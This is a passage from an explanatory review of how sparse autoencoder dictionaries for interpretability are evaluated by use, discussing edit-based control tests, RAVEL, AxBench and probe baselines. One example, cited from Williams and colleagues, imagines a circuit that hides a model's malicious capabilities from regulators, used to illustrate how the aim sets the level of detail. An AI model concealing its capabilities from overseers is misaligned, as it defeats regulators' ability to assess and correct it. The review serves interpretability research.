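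Martin and colleagues agreed that task-based tests matter, but replied that people segment the same photograph consistently enough for their drawings to serve as a standard without any task. They also wanted a standard that did not favour any particular cue or algorithm, so that researchers could keep using it as methods changed.

That reply is weaker for neural networks, because nobody can outline the parts of an activation by eye. The closest substitute for agreement between annotators is agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds, and this agreement varies widely between studies.

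### Different descriptions for different purposes

Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the one real structure of a network. They draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up differently, each suited to a different aim. The best decomposition for controlling a network's output may not be the best for detecting deception. Leask and colleagues came to a similar practical conclusion from their GPT-2 dictionaries, suggesting that researchers choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

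An example from Williams and colleagues' discussion of ethics also shows how an aim can set the level of detail. They imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides malicious capabilities from regulators, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the last withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A single latent for "withholding information" would be enough to find all three, but it would be little help to a developer who wants to remove only the first.

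Pluralism doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. A mechanistic explanation has to identify causes, so it should help someone predict what an intervention will do. Topic and Language could both meet that standard, but splitting the texts by coin toss could not.

Discovery is harder to fit into this view. Researchers train autoencoders without labels partly to find features that nobody has thought of, and nobody can write a task about such a feature in advance. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* gives a small example, using a task that depends on three attributes of a sentence: who receives something, who gives it, and the order of their names. The autoencoders also had latents for the gender of names. Of the attention heads studied, which are components that move information between tokens, only one had a significant number of these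 latents. Earlier work on the task had not reported this, but finding it does not improve an autoencoder's score on a test of control over the three attributes.

A defender of use-based tests can fairly reply that a discovery must eventually help someone predict or change something. But researchers can't use that requirement to judge beforehand which method is more likely to produce discoveries.

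### Editing at most k latents

Makelov and colleagues designed a test of control that ignores what the latents mean. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute, for example one in which John gives a book to Mary and one in which he gives it to Anna. Let x be the network's activation on the first sentence and x′ its activation on the second. The researchers look for a set R of latents to remove from x, and a set A to add from those active on the second sentence, that bring the result as close as possible to x′:

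minimise ‖ x − Σ fᵢ·dᵢ + Σ f′ⱼ·dⱼ − x′ ‖, with i in R, j in A, and at most k latents in the two sets together

Here f is a latent's weight on the first sentence, f′ is its weight on the second, and d is its direction. Trying every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy search, which picks the best available edit at each step. They then run the network with the edited activation and check whether it makes the same prediction as it does with x′.

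The search starts over for each pair, so a dictionary can pass with different latents each time, and nobody has to label them. This allows decompositions no one anticipated to pass. But a dictionary can also pass trivially if the search changes a great many latents or replaces nearly the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore report both the number of edits and the share of the reconstruction that the removed latents contributed.

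Two to six edits using autoencoders trained on such sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. Most results for the giver were unclear, because the network's prediction often matched the target without any edit. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits to have a measurable effect, and those edits sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. These web-text autoencoders gave about as much control as autoencoders trained on the task with their directions frozen at random values. This is weak evidence against general dictionaries, because Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders exhaustively, but it fits the pluralist view that a dictionary can suit one purpose and not another.

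The limit on edits brings the question of detail back in. Makelov and colleagues describe several dictionaries that could all represent these sentences. The table counts each removal and each addition as one edit:

| Dictionary | Latents active per sentence | Edits to change the recipient | Edits to change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for recipient, giver and order | 3 | 2 | 2 |
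| The same, with extra latents for each name's gender | 5 | 2, or 4 if the gender changes | 2 |
| Latents that combine a name with the order | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One latent for each full combination | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a limit of two edits, the second and third dictionaries each fail to complete one kind of change that they could complete with four. Yet the third is hardly a rival account of the network, because it can copy the first exactly if each of its latents adds a name's vector and half the order vector. Makelov and colleagues found that versions built from real activations behaved much like this.

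The last dictionary passes every test with two edits, although it is the least informative. With the 216 names in the data, it would need about 93,000 latents, and every edit would replace the entire reconstruction. A limit on the number of edits therefore favours dictionaries that memorise combinations, unless the score also counts how much each edit replaces.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

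An edit can have its intended effect and also cause unintended changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for both, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

To test a proposed continent feature, they give the network a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in, but set the feature to the value it has when the network reads a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to Asia. They then make the same edit while the network completes a sentence about the language people speak in Paris, where the answer should still be French. This gives three scores:

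- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's value.
- Iso (for isolation) is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle = ½ · (Cause + Iso).

Editing a larger part of the activation generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. The best Disentangle scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over all the attributes, were:

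| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 0.601 | 0.656 |

The table lacks a baseline for these numbers. Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that the network already answered correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause and about 1 on Iso, or about 0.50 overall. The autoencoder scored slightly below that, perhaps partly because its reconstruction is imperfect, so passing an activation through it can disturb the network even without an intended change. The two subspace methods had an advantage because they trained on examples of the correct answer after each edit.

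All five supervised methods had trouble changing a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. Because the methods had different training objectives, this shared difficulty suggests that the network ties these attributes together. If so, even a perfect dictionary could not score 1, because of which attributes are on the list. Other pairs of attributes, such as continent and time zone, only seemed inseparable. When the training objective ignored side effects, editing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, but adding a penalty for side effects largely separated the two.

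RAVEL has become one of the steadier tests of dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an average Disentangle score of 0.706 for a public dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. With one run each, two dictionaries' Disentangle scores need to differ by only 0.004 for the difference to be reliable, although their scores on Cause alone need to differ by 0.075. This steadiness does not show that the test is valid, and dictionaries kept close to random directions matched trained ones on it. Researchers also cannot check RAVEL against a perfect dictionary for artificial data, because it needs a real language model to answer the prompts.

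### Competition from probes and prompts

If use is the standard, a dictionary must also be compared with methods that decompose nothing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, and a language model wrote texts containing each concept. The methods that needed training had 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

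One task was to detect the concept in new texts, including hard cases in which a word has a different meaning from the intended one. The other was steering, which means making the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

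score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score 0. This stops a method from succeeding by repeating the concept until the text is unreadable.

Prompting steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Dictionaries did worse than difference in means on both tasks. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

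Those descriptions may have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents for Gemma 2 9B with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched tags to latents with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is, dropped rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each pair. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

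The improvement shows that a steering score depends on a latent's label and the strength of the edit as well as on the latent itself. But Wu and colleagues had to use the latent labelled with a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen could leave out any concept without a good latent, so their result shows that dictionaries contain some effective latents, but not that a dictionary will have one for whatever concept a user needs.

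Dictionaries have done no better as aids to classification. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers built on latents in conditions where a good decomposition might compensate for poor data: as few as two training examples, positive cases as rare as 5% or as common as 95%, and up to half of the labels flipped. Adding these classifiers to the available methods brought no average improvement in any of the conditions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* adds that such classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression with scarce data and noisy labels, and that Google DeepMind had a similar result on a safety-related task.

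These results are a good reason to try a probe or a prompt first if one can name the concept and has labelled examples. They are much weaker evidence about whether a dictionary has found the right parts. Difference in means requires the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder is trained without information about which concepts a test will use. A prompt steers well partly because developers trained the model to follow instructions, and it reveals nothing about how the network represents the concept. Shi and colleagues point out that even a successful probe supports only a fairly weak claim about a feature, and that a stronger claim requires an intervention.

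### Several winners, chosen by the task

The hundred texts show how much a use-based ranking depends on the choice of task. Suppose researchers want to edit an activation so that the network treats an English algebra text as a different kind of mathematics text. Combined has the latents of both Topic and Language, and the six-way dictionary has one latent for each pairing of topic and language. The edits needed are:

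| Change | Topic | Language | Combined | Six-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra to geometry | 2 | Impossible | 2 | 2 |
| English to French | Impossible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible | 4 | 2 |

A benchmark with only the first task would rank Topic above Language, just as a reference list of topics would. The choice of tasks therefore affects the ranking in the same way as the choice of reference concepts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own test, which they compare to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". Williams and colleagues would accept that the ranking changes with the aim. That is reasonable for a developer with one task, but the designers of a general benchmark still have to decide how much each task counts.

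Even demanding causal tests can leave ties, such as the 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network. In the table, Combined and the six-way dictionary tie because both make all three changes. A limit of two edits would favour the six-way dictionary, and a limit on how much an edit replaces would favour Combined. Neither limit is evidence about which latents correspond to the network's own features.

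A use-based test can rule out a decomposition that people would readily approve, provided the test measures the network's own behaviour. Makelov and colleagues tried describing their sentences by the first, second and third names that appear, which seems at least as natural as describing them by recipient, giver and order. Dictionaries built on that description approximated the network's behaviour poorly.

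Some tests that appear to measure use do not. Targeted Probe Perturbation, one of the tests in SAEBench, removes the latents that most affect a classifier for one profession, then checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. Researchers train these classifiers themselves, so the score does not depend on the network's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that, on artificial data with known features, the score from removing ten latents had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of a dictionary's directions.
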